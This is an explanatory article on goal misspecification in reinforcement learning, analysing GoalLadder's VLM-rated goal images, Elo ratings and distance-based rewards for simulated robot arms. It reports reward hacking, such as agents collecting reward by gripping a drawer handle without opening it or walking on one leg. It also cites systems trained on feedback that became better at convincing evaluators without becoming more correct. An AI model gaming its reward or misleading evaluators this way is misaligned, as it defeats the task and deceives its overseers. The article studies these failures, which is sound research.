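# Goal Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning: When an Agent Pursues Its Own Best-Guess Image of the Goal

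## The true task, the proxy and the goal image

Goal misspecification occurs when the objective an AI system trains on is an imperfect stand-in for the one its designers have in mind, and the system ends up doing something they did not intend. Many of the known examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the score. Some recent systems instead choose or generate a *goal image*, a picture of what success seems to look like, and learn to make the world match it. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) trains simulated robot arms this way from a one-line instruction, with the highest-rated camera image as the target. The goal image stands in for a task nobody has written down, and if it is wrong, practice makes the agent better at reaching the wrong state.

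### A robot and a drawer

Picture a robot arm in front of a cabinet with three drawers. A camera looks on, and a person wants the middle drawer open. The *state* is the full condition of the scene at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints, how far out each drawer is, what stands on top of the cabinet. An *action* is the next motor command. The *policy* is the learned rule that chooses an action in each situation. After every action the arm receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

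G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the arm gets a single reward of 1 for opening the drawer. The return is 1 if it opens the drawer on the first step and 0.81 if it opens it on the third. Training adjusts the policy only to increase the average return, so anything the person cares about has no influence on training if it doesn't affect the reward.

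In a simulator the reward is easy to write, because the program already stores the drawer's position. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a simulated attempt as a success when the middle drawer is at least 54 millimetres open, a distance read directly from the simulator. A camera image contains only colour values, so the drawer's position has to be inferred from them. To write a reward by hand, a programmer would need code that finds the right drawer, distinguishes it from the arm in front of it and converts a shift in pixels into millimetres, and that still works when the lighting changes.

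Even when Zakharov and Whiteson trained an arm on the drawer task with the simulator's own hand-written reward, the arm sometimes learned to reach the drawer but never to pull the handle. They take this as evidence that good rewards are hard to design. That may be right, but a learner can also get stuck halfway under a good reward, and the result does not show which explanation is correct.

### The task meant and the task set

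The *true objective* is what the person setting the task wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here it is something like "the middle drawer open, nothing broken". The *proxy objective* is the measurable quantity that training increases in its place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses *goal misspecification* for cases where the specified objective is an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, leading to unintended behaviour. In an experiment it gives as an example, AI systems that learned from feedback on their answers got better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

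*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that misspecification is unavoidable in practice because high-level human goals are hard to translate into mathematics. The argument is plausible for general-purpose AI, which is its subject, but less convincing for a single drawer in a simulator, where the drawer's position in millimetres captures most of what anyone wants. Specifying the goal becomes difficult again when only camera images are available.

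*Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure. The training reward is right, but the policy learns a wrong goal that earns the same reward during training. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Similarly, if the arm trained only on cabinets where the requested drawer was in the middle, it could open the middle drawer even when the person wanted the top one.

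We can tell the failures apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. If an arm opens the wrong drawer and would get a low score for it, the arm has misgeneralised; if it would get a high score, the reward is misspecified. The literature does not always separate the terms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms and near relations of reward hacking. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More varied training scenes may cure misgeneralisation, but an arm that is matching the wrong goal image can keep doing so even after practising on a thousand cabinets.

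### When a higher proxy score means a worse result

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy while the true objective does not improve or gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when this is possible. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π. A proxy is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

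J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, somewhere in the set there is a switch of policy that looks like an improvement and is a loss.

This example of such a switch uses invented numbers. Each attempt receives one score, at its end. The true reward is 1 if the middle drawer is open and 0 if it is shut. The proxy is minus the distance between the last camera image and a goal image, which shows the drawer open and the arm raised to the left. Policy A opens the drawer but leaves the arm low on the right. Because the arm fills much of the image, the distance is 4 and the proxy score is −4. Policy B raises the arm to the left but never touches the drawer, and its proxy score is −1. Switching from A to B therefore raises the proxy by 3 and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.

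If B is replaced by policy C, which leaves the arm low on the right and the drawer shut, C gets a proxy score of −6 and a true return of 0. The proxy and the true reward rank A and C the same way, so the same proxy is now unhackable. Hackability therefore depends on which policies are available, and a more capable learner has more of them available. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. They also showed that for finite sets of policies, there are always unhackable pairs of rewards that meet neither condition.

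*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this standard is too restrictive, since almost every useful proxy fails it. It instead defines hacking relative to a reference policy, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates that definition formally. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, which rules out proxies that were never reasonable. Hacking has occurred if the policy with the highest proxy score earns less true return than the reference policy, whereas the definition of Skalse and colleagues requires only that a loss be possible. Suppose the reference policy opens the drawer in one attempt out of five, for a true return of 0.2. If training on the proxy ends at policy B, whose true return is 0, that is hacking. If it ends at a policy that opens the drawer half the time, that is not hacking, however odd the proxy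 is.

Wang and colleagues state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Skalse and colleagues trace the law to Goodhart's work of 1975.

### From a wish to a distance

An agent that trains on a goal image stands three translations away from the person's wish.

A person first expresses what they want as an instruction. "Open the drawer" doesn't specify which drawer, how far to open it, or what to do about the glass standing in the way. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of setting a dinner table, where a request to put out the utensils, the napkin and the plate doesn't specify where the fork goes. A person who cares about its exact position has to describe it in centimetres. Most of these missing details are obvious to another person, but the instruction doesn't state them.

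The system then turns the instruction into an image, either by picking one from the robot's camera recordings or by using an image generator to edit a photograph of the current scene. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues, 2026) describes how generated images go wrong: the wrong object moves, the right object ends up in the wrong state, things change that the instruction never mentioned, or an object appears from nowhere. An image also has to include details that the instruction left out. If the instruction is to open a drawer, the image has to show it open by a particular amount and in particular lighting.

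Last, the image becomes a number. A neural network ψ turns each image into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers, and the reward is the negative of the distance between two embeddings:

reward = −‖ψ(current image) − ψ(goal image)‖

The reward rises toward a maximum of zero as the match gets closer. Nothing built into the network separates the differences that matter to the task from those that don't. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) explains that a single state can look different from another viewpoint or in other light, and that two different states can look much alike. Moving a lamp, for example, may change the embedding more than opening the drawer by two centimetres would. Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that visual similarity may be a limited proxy for task progress.

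Wang and colleagues describe this kind of loss as compression. Reducing a rich objective to a simple score gives different behaviours the same score, so training cannot favour the good ones.

### Four errors

A goal image can mislead an agent in four ways. The labels below are this reference's own and are not standard terms.

| Error | What goes wrong | Drawer example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection error | The system chooses the wrong image as the goal. | The chosen image shows the gripper touching the handle of a shut drawer. |
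| Content error | The image omits something the task requires, or includes something it does not. | The middle drawer is open, but the glass on the cabinet has vanished. |
| Distance error | States that look close to the goal image are not close to finishing the task. | A shut drawer with the arm in the pictured pose scores better than an open drawer with the arm elsewhere. |
| Feasibility error | The image shows a state the agent cannot reach. | The drawer is out farther than its rails allow. |

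The arithmetic with policies A and B was a case of distance error. The goal image there was fine.

Selection errors begin with the judge, which in many of these systems is a *vision-language model* (VLM), a model that takes images and text and answers questions about them. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) reports that ready-made VLMs are unreliable at judging fine-grained task progress, where the images to compare were taken roughly one to five seconds apart. That is about the time between a drawer being shut and being two centimetres open. Mistakes about the object also matter. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, rewards computed from camera images taught a robot arm to open a drawer it had not been asked to open.

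The errors can occur together, and selection errors are not always easy to distinguish from content errors. An image of the top drawer open is the wrong image to select, but if every available image shows the top drawer, a better judge cannot select a correct one. The labels are useful mainly because the errors need different fixes. A more accurate judge does not fix a distance error. If the glass has vanished from the goal image, a better embedding only guides the arm more efficiently towards the wrong goal.

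### What one picture cannot show

Some things are missing from a goal image even when it is correct in every visible detail.

*Hidden state* is the clearest case. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes a challenge for household robots, points out that a goal image is underspecified when objects are out of view, and that images are poorly suited to asking for one object inside another. If the task becomes "put the spoon in the drawer and shut it", the final image shows a shut drawer whether the spoon is inside or has slipped behind the cabinet.

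A goal image also doesn't show how the robot reached the end state. An arm that opens the drawer gently and one that first hits the cabinet twice can leave identical final images. In *RoboGrade*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues (2026) graded about 2,300 recorded attempts by real robots, noting harmful events such as collisions, spills and damage, and counting retries. The successful attempts differed greatly in how they were carried out, and 38.9% of them involved harm, a retry or both. This is not a rate for robots in general, because the recordings come from 23 sources, some of which exist to collect failures.

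The gap shows up in simulation too. *Video2World* (2026) tests coding agents that build interactive simulations from videos of robots. In one run, the objects ended up stacked, within half a centimetre of the correct relative position, but the attempt scored zero because the arm had not returned as the task required and the gripper failed a mechanical check.

Harm outside the camera's view does not appear in the image. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the example of a robot that accidentally knocks over a vase. They call the result detrimental because it is worse than if nobody had deployed the robot. They also stress that the usual worry about AI is damage caused without malice, as a by-product of pursuing something else. If the vase is to the left of the camera's view, knocking it over does not change the reward for opening the drawer.

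Researchers who judge robots on whole videos disagree about whether a result must last to count as a success. *WorldFailBench* (2026) instructs its judge to record a success once the completed state has appeared, even if the state changes afterwards. *RoboJev* (2026) requires completion by the end of the attempt and counts a dropped object as a failure. If a robot opens a drawer that slides shut as soon as the arm lets go, it succeeds under the first rule but fails under the second. Navasardyan and colleagues found the same disagreement when they compared their scores with the judgements of human evaluators, some of whom could credit a robot for lifting an object that it then dropped.

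A single image shows only one moment, so it cannot express either rule. The return partly makes up for this, because an agent that collects a reward at every step gains more by matching the image for many steps than by matching it once. Training therefore favours a drawer that stays open until the last step of the attempt. The reward does not cover what happens afterwards, and the arm may simply be holding the drawer in place.

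### What one picture fixes by accident

A photograph also records many details that the person never asked for. Sundaresan and colleagues say that goal images over-specify the goal, and that changes in lighting, the look of objects or the background can disrupt the robot. *RoboCat* (2023) adds the positions of irrelevant objects to this list. Sundaresan and colleagues gave their robot line drawings of the desired scene instead, and left the arm out of the sketches they drew by hand for training. When there were distracting objects on the counter, human raters scored the sketch-guided robot about 1.6 times as high as an image-guided one for getting positions right.

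Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, measured the effect of clutter more directly. One version of their robot received a goal image and had to push an object to the place shown. The other received two clicked points, one on the object and one on the destination. With one object on the table, the goal-image version succeeded in 60% of trials and the clicked-point version in 85%. With five objects, the figures were 30% and 50%. To make a goal image, a person did the task by hand and photographed the result, and in a crowded scene it is easy to nudge a neighbouring object by accident. Bui and colleagues suspect that these accidental shifts distracted the robot from the push. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, and they ran only 10 trials for each cluttered scene.

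Both of these robots learned by imitating demonstrations, so the surplus detail was a distraction. It is a worse problem for an agent whose reward is based on distance to the image, because the agent earns reward for reproducing the detail. Zakharov and Whiteson assume only that some image can represent the goal, and they note that it need not be the only one. Many images could show an open drawer, but the reward measures the distance to one of them. If the arm in that image is still gripping the handle, an arm that opens the drawer and then withdraws will score lower than one that keeps holding the handle.

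## GoalLadder: training an agent to match its top-rated image

GoalLadder starts training with a one-line instruction and no usable goal image, so it looks for a target among the frames the robot's camera records during practice. A VLM compares frames in pairs, and a rating system borrowed from chess converts the results into ratings. Zakharov and Whiteson treat the highest-rated image as the agent's "current best guess for the true task objective". The agent trains to match that image until another image is rated higher.

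### From practice to candidate goals

Each pass through the training loop begins with an *episode*, in which the agent attempts the task once from a fresh start using its current policy. The agent learns through *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous motor commands. SAC favours policies with some randomness in their actions, so the arm keeps trying different movements.

Every 500 steps in the robot tasks, the system draws five random frames from the latest episode and sends each one to the VLM with the current top-rated goal and the instruction. The VLM is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from December 2024. The prompt has four questions: what the first image shows, what the second shows, whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal, and which achieves it better. If the VLM picks the new frame, the system adds it to a small store of candidate goals. If the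 VLM picks the current goal or finds no difference, the system discards the new frame.

At the start, the store holds only random frames, and none is likely to show an open drawer because the agent has never opened one. The top-rated frame may be one with the gripper near the handle. Once the agent has learned to reach the handle, it will sometimes tug the drawer slightly open by accident, and a frame showing this can become the new top-rated image. The method therefore trains the agent on wrong goals at first, by design, as steps towards the right one. An image of a shut drawer with the gripper on its handle is a useful target early in training, but it is a selection error if it is still rated highest at the end.

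If the VLM filter rejects a good frame, little is lost, since the agent will probably produce a similar one in a later episode. Accepting a bad frame does more harm because that frame enters the store. Between one change of target and the next, the VLM compares 50 frames with the top-rated goal. If it wrongly preferred a worse frame one time in ten, about five bad candidates would enter the store in that period.

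### Rating the candidates

When a new candidate beats the target, it enters the store with the average rating of the candidates already there. This lets it catch up quickly but keeps it from becoming the target after a single comparison. In each session, the system also draws five pairs from the store, gives each pair to the VLM with the same prompt, and adjusts both ratings after every answer.

The adjustment follows the Elo system, which chess uses to rank players. If candidates i and j have ratings eᵢ and eⱼ, the expected score of i is

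Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((eⱼ − eᵢ)/C))

and after the comparison its rating becomes

eᵢ ← eᵢ + T(Sᵢ − Eᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the actual result. Zakharov and Whiteson took the usual chess values for the two constants. C is 400, which sets how strongly a rating gap affects the expected score, and T is 32, which sets how fast ratings move.

The GoalLadder paper lists the possible results as −1, 1 and 0, for a win, a loss and a draw. With these values, the winner would lose points. Swapping the signs doesn't fully fix the formula, because the two expected scores always add up to 1 while results of 1 and −1 add up to 0, so every comparison would remove 32 points from the pair. The example below uses the chess convention, in which a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Good images rose to the top in the experiments, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the code.

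Suppose the top-rated goal shows the gripper on the handle of a shut drawer and has a rating of 1,100. A new frame shows the drawer two centimetres open and has entered at the average, 1,000. (The ratings are invented.) The expected score of the new frame is

1 / (1 + 10^(100/400)) ≈ 0.36

If the VLM picks the new frame, that frame gains 32 × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 20.5 points and the old one loses as many, which leaves them at 1,020.5 and 1,079.5. If the VLM picks the old frame, the old frame gains only 11.5 points and the new one loses as many, because that result was expected. The new frame needs three wins in a row against the old one to overtake it.

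The system can absorb a fair number of mistakes this way. If two candidates meet again and again, and the VLM picks the better one with probability p, the gap between them drifts towards the point where the expected score equals p:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

In *VLM-AR3L*, a separate project, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured p for the same VLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash. On 100 image pairs per task, it labelled 91% correctly for balancing a pole on a cart, 87% for sweeping a cube into a hole and 84% for opening a drawer. At 84%, the rating gap between the better and worse image settles at around 290 points. One wrong answer then lowers the better image's rating by about 27 points, far too little to put it behind. At 60%, the gap is only about 70 points, and a short run of errors can reverse the order. Below 50%, the worse image ends up with the higher rating, and more comparisons only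 reinforce the error.

The 84% figure is probably too high for the comparisons that matter most. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) sorted image pairs by their difference in true task progress and found that VLM errors generally became more common as that difference shrank. GoalLadder's store fills with good frames as training goes on, so its later comparisons are mostly between images showing similar progress. The system also compares only 50 pairs between changes of target, so with ten candidates, each one takes part in about ten comparisons.

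### Changing the target

Every 5,000 steps, the system adopts the highest-rated candidate as its new target and drops the lowest-rated ones until ten remain. Zakharov and Whiteson chose a fixed interval so that a sudden or mistaken change in the top-rated candidate would not immediately disrupt training.

SAC learns from a *replay buffer*, a large store of past steps, each recorded with its situation, action, outcome and reward. When the target changes from "gripper on the handle" to "drawer slightly open", the stored rewards still measure closeness to the old image. If they were left unchanged, the agent would learn from contradictory rewards for the same situation. GoalLadder therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step against the new target. This method, called *relabelling*, comes from *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which needed it because its reward also changed during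 training. Relabelling significantly improved learning in *PEBBLE*'s test on a simulated four-legged robot.

Relabelling lets the agent reuse old experience when its goal is revised. Suppose the arm knocked the drawer open by accident early in training, when the target was still the gripper on the handle. That step earned little reward at the time but earns a lot after the revision, so the agent can learn from it without repeating the accident. Relabelling also applies bad revisions to old experience. If a wrong image becomes the top-rated one, every stored reward changes to match it, and none still reflects a better goal.

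| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Vision-language model | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Time between feedback sessions | 500 steps (robot arm), 2,000 steps (classic control) |
| Comparisons per session | 5 new frames against the top-rated goal, 5 pairs of candidates |
| Candidates kept | 10 |
| Elo constants | C = 400, T = 32 |
| Time between changes of target | 5,000 steps |
| Length of the embedding | 16 numbers |
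| Power applied to the reward | 20 |

### What the agent earns for a close match

The VLM's answers only determine which image is the target. The reward at each step comes from a separate network that has no access to the instruction.

That network is an *autoencoder*. Its encoder compresses a camera image into an embedding, and its decoder rebuilds an approximate image from the embedding alone. The images have 256 by 256 pixels, or almost 200,000 colour values, and the embedding has 16 numbers. Training penalises the difference between the original and rebuilt images, with a second, smaller penalty that keeps the embeddings close to a fixed statistical distribution. The network keeps training on the agent's camera images, which need no labels. The system computes rewards with a frozen copy of the network, which it replaces every 5,000 steps, so that the distance measure doesn't change at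 every step.

The raw reward is the negative straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two 16-number embeddings. GoalLadder rescales this to run from 0 to 1 and raises it to the 20th power. A perfect match still earns 1, but a rescaled score of 0.99 earns 0.82, 0.95 earns 0.36, 0.9 earns 0.12 and 0.8 earns about 0.01. Zakharov and Whiteson wanted the agent to gain proportionally more the closer it came to the target. As a result, the reward is almost flat far from the target, which may be one reason the intermediate targets help.

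Under this rule, mismatches in irrelevant details of the image can sharply reduce the reward. Suppose the target shows the drawer open with the gripper on its handle. An arm that opens the drawer and then withdraws gets a rescaled score of 0.90, while an arm that strikes the pictured pose in front of a shut drawer gets 0.93 (the numbers are again invented). The withdrawn arm's score is only a tenth below the maximum, but after the power is applied, it earns 0.12 per step and the posing arm earns 0.23, almost twice as much for failing the task. Raising scores to a power never changes which of two states scores higher, so the error was already present in the distance measure, and the power increases its effect on the reward.

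The autoencoder could plausibly make that kind of error because its training gives every pixel the same weight. The arm covers many pixels and moves constantly, while a drawer sliding out by two centimetres changes few of them. The network has only 16 numbers available, so training favours using them to represent the arm.

Reproducing the whole frame may do no harm in the tasks GoalLadder has been tested on. The arm usually has to hold the handle to open the drawer, so a frame of a success shows both the arm on the handle and the open drawer, and an agent that reproduces that frame also opens the drawer. The target comes from the robot's own camera in the same simulated scene, so the viewpoint, lighting and background already match. A feasibility error is also unlikely, because the robot has recorded every candidate itself. A photograph taken elsewhere would not provide these advantages.

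### The methods it competed with

Two earlier methods also train an agent from a text instruction and camera images, without any goal image.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) introduces VLM-RM, a method that computes rewards with CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, trained so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. The reward is the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between the embeddings of the current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". With this reward, a simulated humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position, but not to stand on one leg or cross its arms. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, training worked only after Rocamonde and colleagues added realistic textures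 to the hill and the car, which suggests that CLIP works poorly on images that don't look like photographs.

They also had a partial remedy for irrelevant detail. A second sentence describes the scene in its neutral state, for example "a humanoid robot", and the method gives less weight to image features that do not lie along the line from the neutral description to the goal. GoalLadder has no comparable remedy, and its distance counts all 16 numbers equally.

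*RL-VLM-F* is the closer relative. It also shows pairs of images to a VLM and records which one better achieves the goal, but it uses the answers to train a reward model, a network r that gives any image a score. Training fits the scores to the recorded answers through the formula

P(image 1 beats image 0) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

This is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, and it is the same curve as Elo's expected score with the ratings on a different scale (r = e × ln 10 / 400). Both methods therefore use the same statistical model of the VLM's answers. GoalLadder uses it to rate about ten particular images, each of which the VLM sees many times, so later answers can correct an early mistake. RL-VLM-F uses it to train a network, which has to generalise from thousands of answers about images that mostly appear once. The wrong answers stay in the training set, and the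 network may learn to reproduce them.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) provides some independent evidence that this happens. It added the reward from RL-VLM-F to a true reward for finishing the task. The added reward sped up learning on two tasks, opening a window and operating a microwave, but hindered it on three others, where labelling errors could steer the agent to inferior policies. The paper's remedy is to use the VLM's judgements only for *potential-based shaping*, which rewards the agent for the change in its progress score from one step to the next. The agent then gains nothing by lingering in a state that merely looks good, and the true reward still determines which policy is best. GoalLadder cannot use this remedy because it has no true reward. Its agent earns the matching score at every step for as long as it holds the pose.

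GoalLadder avoids most of the labelling problem, but its embedding contains no information about the task. Between the starting position and the target, the agent is guided only by how closely its current image resembles the target. A reward model trained on VLM answers includes at least some task information in its score for every image. GoalLadder should make selection errors rarer, but it does nothing to limit distance errors.

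### Seven simulated tasks

Zakharov and Whiteson tested GoalLadder on two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They also tested it on five tasks for a simulated robot arm from the Metaworld benchmark: opening a drawer, closing a drawer, opening a window, pressing a button and sweeping a cube into a hole. They trained three agents per task from different random seeds. Training one agent took about 45 hours.

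GoalLadder's final success rate averaged about 95% across the seven tasks. The best competitor, RL-VLM-F, reached about 45% with the same VLM and query rate. VLM-RM failed on almost every task, as did the text version of RoboCLIP, which scores whole videos of the robot against a description.

As training went on, the top-rated images changed as expected, showing the car closer to the hilltop and the robot arm closer to finishing its task. In the window task, no candidate stood out for about the first 50,000 steps. Then a clearly better frame appeared, and its rating was soon well above the rest. Zakharov and Whiteson report that the best goal consistently came to have the highest rating on every task, despite the VLM's mistakes.

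RL-VLM-F's 45% average is uneven across tasks. It managed both classic control problems and closing the drawer. If it solved those three completely, they account for 43 of the 45 points, and its average on the four harder tasks was only about 4%. However, Chen and colleagues ran RL-VLM-F with the same VLM and report 100% on both opening the drawer and sweeping the cube into the hole.

To explain the gap, Zakharov and Whiteson suggest that RL-VLM-F needs more feedback and a way to deal with wrong labels. Chen and colleagues did use more feedback, 50 pairs per 1,000 steps compared with 20 in GoalLadder's schedule. But the original RL-VLM-F experiments worked with only ten per 1,000 steps, although they could run up to a total of 20,000, so the query rate can't be the whole explanation. The scenes also differed. Wang and colleagues made the robot transparent in their images so that the VLM could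 concentrate on the object, started the gripper near the object, and moved the camera to centre the object. Chen and colleagues kept the last two changes, and they report each agent's best checkpoint rather than its final state. Zakharov and Whiteson changed nothing in the scenes, which makes their test harder and arguably more realistic. GoalLadder seems to cope with unprepared scenes in which RL-VLM-F fails, but it is unknown whether it would still be ahead in prepared ones.

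### 4,500 queries against 15,000 labels

GoalLadder learned the Metaworld tasks after about 4,500 VLM queries on average. Zakharov and Whiteson say PEBBLE needs about 15,000 preference labels to reach the same performance on the same tasks.

RL-VLM-F builds on PEBBLE. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores without a task, rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states, so that there is varied behaviour to compare. A teacher then picks the better clip from pairs of short clips, and a reward model learns from these choices. The teacher can be a person, but in the benchmark experiments it was a program that used the true reward and never made a mistake. Lee and colleagues allowed between 2,500 and 10,000 labels for closing a drawer or opening a window, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer or sweeping the cube.

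GoalLadder uses fewer queries than PEBBLE uses labels, even though its judge makes errors and PEBBLE's did not, but the two numbers count different things. A PEBBLE label compares two ten-step clips, while a GoalLadder query compares two still images. PEBBLE's reward model also has to learn everything about the task from its labels, whereas GoalLadder learns its distance measure from hundreds of thousands of unlabelled camera frames. The saving is real if VLM queries are the main cost. It comes from using visual similarity to provide information that PEBBLE gets from labels, so it should shrink on tasks where appearance is a poor guide to progress.

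### When the benchmark's own reward came second

Zakharov and Whiteson called the agent trained on Metaworld's own reward the "oracle" and meant it as an upper limit. GoalLadder clearly beat it on one task, opening the drawer, where the oracle sometimes stalled at the handle.

The formula for the reward makes the stalling easier to understand. As Chen and colleagues set it out, the reward for each step is

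5 × caging + 5 × opening

where *caging* measures how well the gripper surrounds the handle and *opening* measures how far the drawer has come out. Nobody wants a caged handle for its own sake. The term is there to lead the arm to the right place, but an arm that grips the handle and stops can collect about half the maximum reward for the rest of the episode.

Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps, with no discounting, and both reward terms range from 0 to 1. A policy that grips the handle immediately but never pulls would earn 5 × 500 = 2,500. A policy that earns nothing for 400 steps, then opens the drawer and holds it open for the last 100, would earn 10 × 100 = 1,000. The policy that leaves the drawer shut would therefore earn more. By the definition of Skalse and colleagues, this makes the benchmark's reward a hackable proxy for an open drawer, at least over a set of policies that contains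 these two.

The best policy under this reward still opens the drawer quickly, but an agent may get stuck before finding it, depending on the rest of the set-up. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, where the gripper started near the handle, agents trained on the benchmark's reward opened the drawer every time at their best checkpoint. *Meta-World+* (2025), which revisits the benchmark, explains that the reward's designers wanted PPO, an algorithm that usually needs much more practice than SAC, to reach a high success rate within 20 million steps. GoalLadder's 4,500 queries correspond to a few hundred thousand steps, and a reward that works over 20 million can still mislead an agent in that time.

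Other tasks also suggest that benchmark rewards can be flawed. When the task was to sweep the cube into the hole, Wang and colleagues got better results from a VLM's preferences than from preferences computed from the benchmark's reward. They suspect the cause is a term that rewards grasping the cube, which the arm can push without grasping. Lee and colleagues found a clearer case in a different benchmark, where a simulated two-legged walker earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. It learned to walk on both legs after a human teacher made 200 comparisons.

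So the "oracle" is another proxy, with better access to the simulator's internal state. This makes GoalLadder's win on the drawer task somewhat less impressive, since the agent it beat was not training on the true objective either. But it also means that an imperfect goal image can be worth using if it misleads the agent less than the reward a programmer would have written.

### Limits and missing tests

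Besides the reliance on visual similarity, Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that the method suits only static goals, where a single image can show progress or success.

Chen and colleagues built a small task that shows how strict the restriction to static goals is. An agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. No position on the ring is better than any other, so the images have no correct ranking, and agents trained on a score for individual images failed. Agents succeeded when the reward instead depended on whether the current image improved on an earlier one. An Elo rating is also a score for individual images, so a better VLM would not help GoalLadder here.

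Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, point out a problem with rewarding similarity at every step, which is that similarity to the final state usually doesn't rise steadily during a correct attempt. An arm that has to reach around an obstacle may look less like the goal image halfway through than it did at the start, so GoalLadder's reward would fall while the agent was doing the right thing. Their proposed method rewards the robot only at the end of an attempt. It compares the last image with a bank of successful endings instead of just one, so an object in a different but acceptable position can still count. The idea is sensible, but they have not yet trained a robot this way.

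Schaffer and colleagues discuss GoalLadder as related work but did not run it, and Chen and colleagues tested only its VLM and its main competitor. No one seems to have independently replicated GoalLadder yet. The 95% result is promising, but it comes from three seeds per task in one set of simulated scenes, so it provides little evidence about how the method behaves elsewhere.

The original experiments also don't show which part of the method explains its success. GoalLadder differs from RL-VLM-F in its filter for new frames, its ratings, its embedding and the shape of its reward, and Zakharov and Whiteson report no run that removes only the rating system. Such a run could make every frame that beats the target the new target immediately. If success stayed near 95%, the ratings would be adding little. Another run could give the agent a correct final image at the start and switch the VLM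 off, which would show how much trouble the distance measure causes by itself.

The GoalLadder paper reports no run in which a wrong image finished with the top rating. That is good for the seven tasks, but it leaves the experiments without an example of the failure that the rating system is supposed to prevent. A direct test would deliberately give a wrong image the top rating, train the agent to match it, and then count how many comparisons it takes for the image to lose first place.

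## How a wrong image can keep the top rating

Because a VLM's comparisons can be unreliable, GoalLadder has it compare the candidate images many times and averages the results through Elo ratings. Averaging cancels *random errors*, which differ from one comparison to the next, but not *systematic errors*, which repeat. If the gripper covers the front of a shut drawer so that the drawer looks open, the VLM will probably make the same mistake each time it compares that image, so further comparisons will only raise the wrong image's rating.

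### What repetition can fix

When the VLM picks the right one of two images with probability p, the gap between their ratings settles around 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) points on average, but it never stops moving. A single comparison can shift it by up to 64 points. With GoalLadder's constants, the typical fluctuation is about 76 points, which gives roughly these results:

| p | Average lead of the right image | How often the wrong image is ahead |
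|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 241 points | almost never |
| 0.6 | 70 points | about one time in six |
| 0.5 | 0 points | half the time |
| 0.4 | −70 points | about five times in six |

At p = 0.6, the wrong image will sometimes be ahead when the system picks its next target, and the agent then trains on it for 5,000 steps. That wastes time, but the right image usually regains the lead. At p = 0.4, the wrong image usually leads, however many comparisons the VLM makes.

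The p in this calculation is for one pair of images, but published accuracy figures are averages over many pairs. For example, Chen and colleagues measured 84% for Gemini 2.0 Flash over 100 pairs on the drawer task. A judge that is right 84% of the time about every pair would get this score, and with enough comparisons its ratings would put all 100 pairs in the right order. A judge that is always right about 84 pairs and always wrong about the other 16 would get the same score, but for those 16 pairs p is zero and the wrong image's lead keeps growing. The accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell which kind of judge Gemini 2.0 Flash is.

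### Errors that repeat

In the same test, CLIP, the image-and-text model behind some earlier reward methods, picked the better drawer image only 7% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so CLIP's errors were clearly systematic, and it must have been responding to something that ran opposite to progress. If p were 0.07 for a single pair, the wrong image's rating would settle about 450 points above the better one's.

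Some judges respond more to the order of the images than to their content. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tested Ovis2, an open model with 16 billion parameters, on four Metaworld tasks. For each task, Ovis2 compared 100 images in every pairing and in both orders, for a total of 10,000 comparisons. It chose the second image at least 80% of the time on every task. On the drawer-opening task, it chose the second image 93% of the time and its accuracy was 48%, no better than always giving the same answer.

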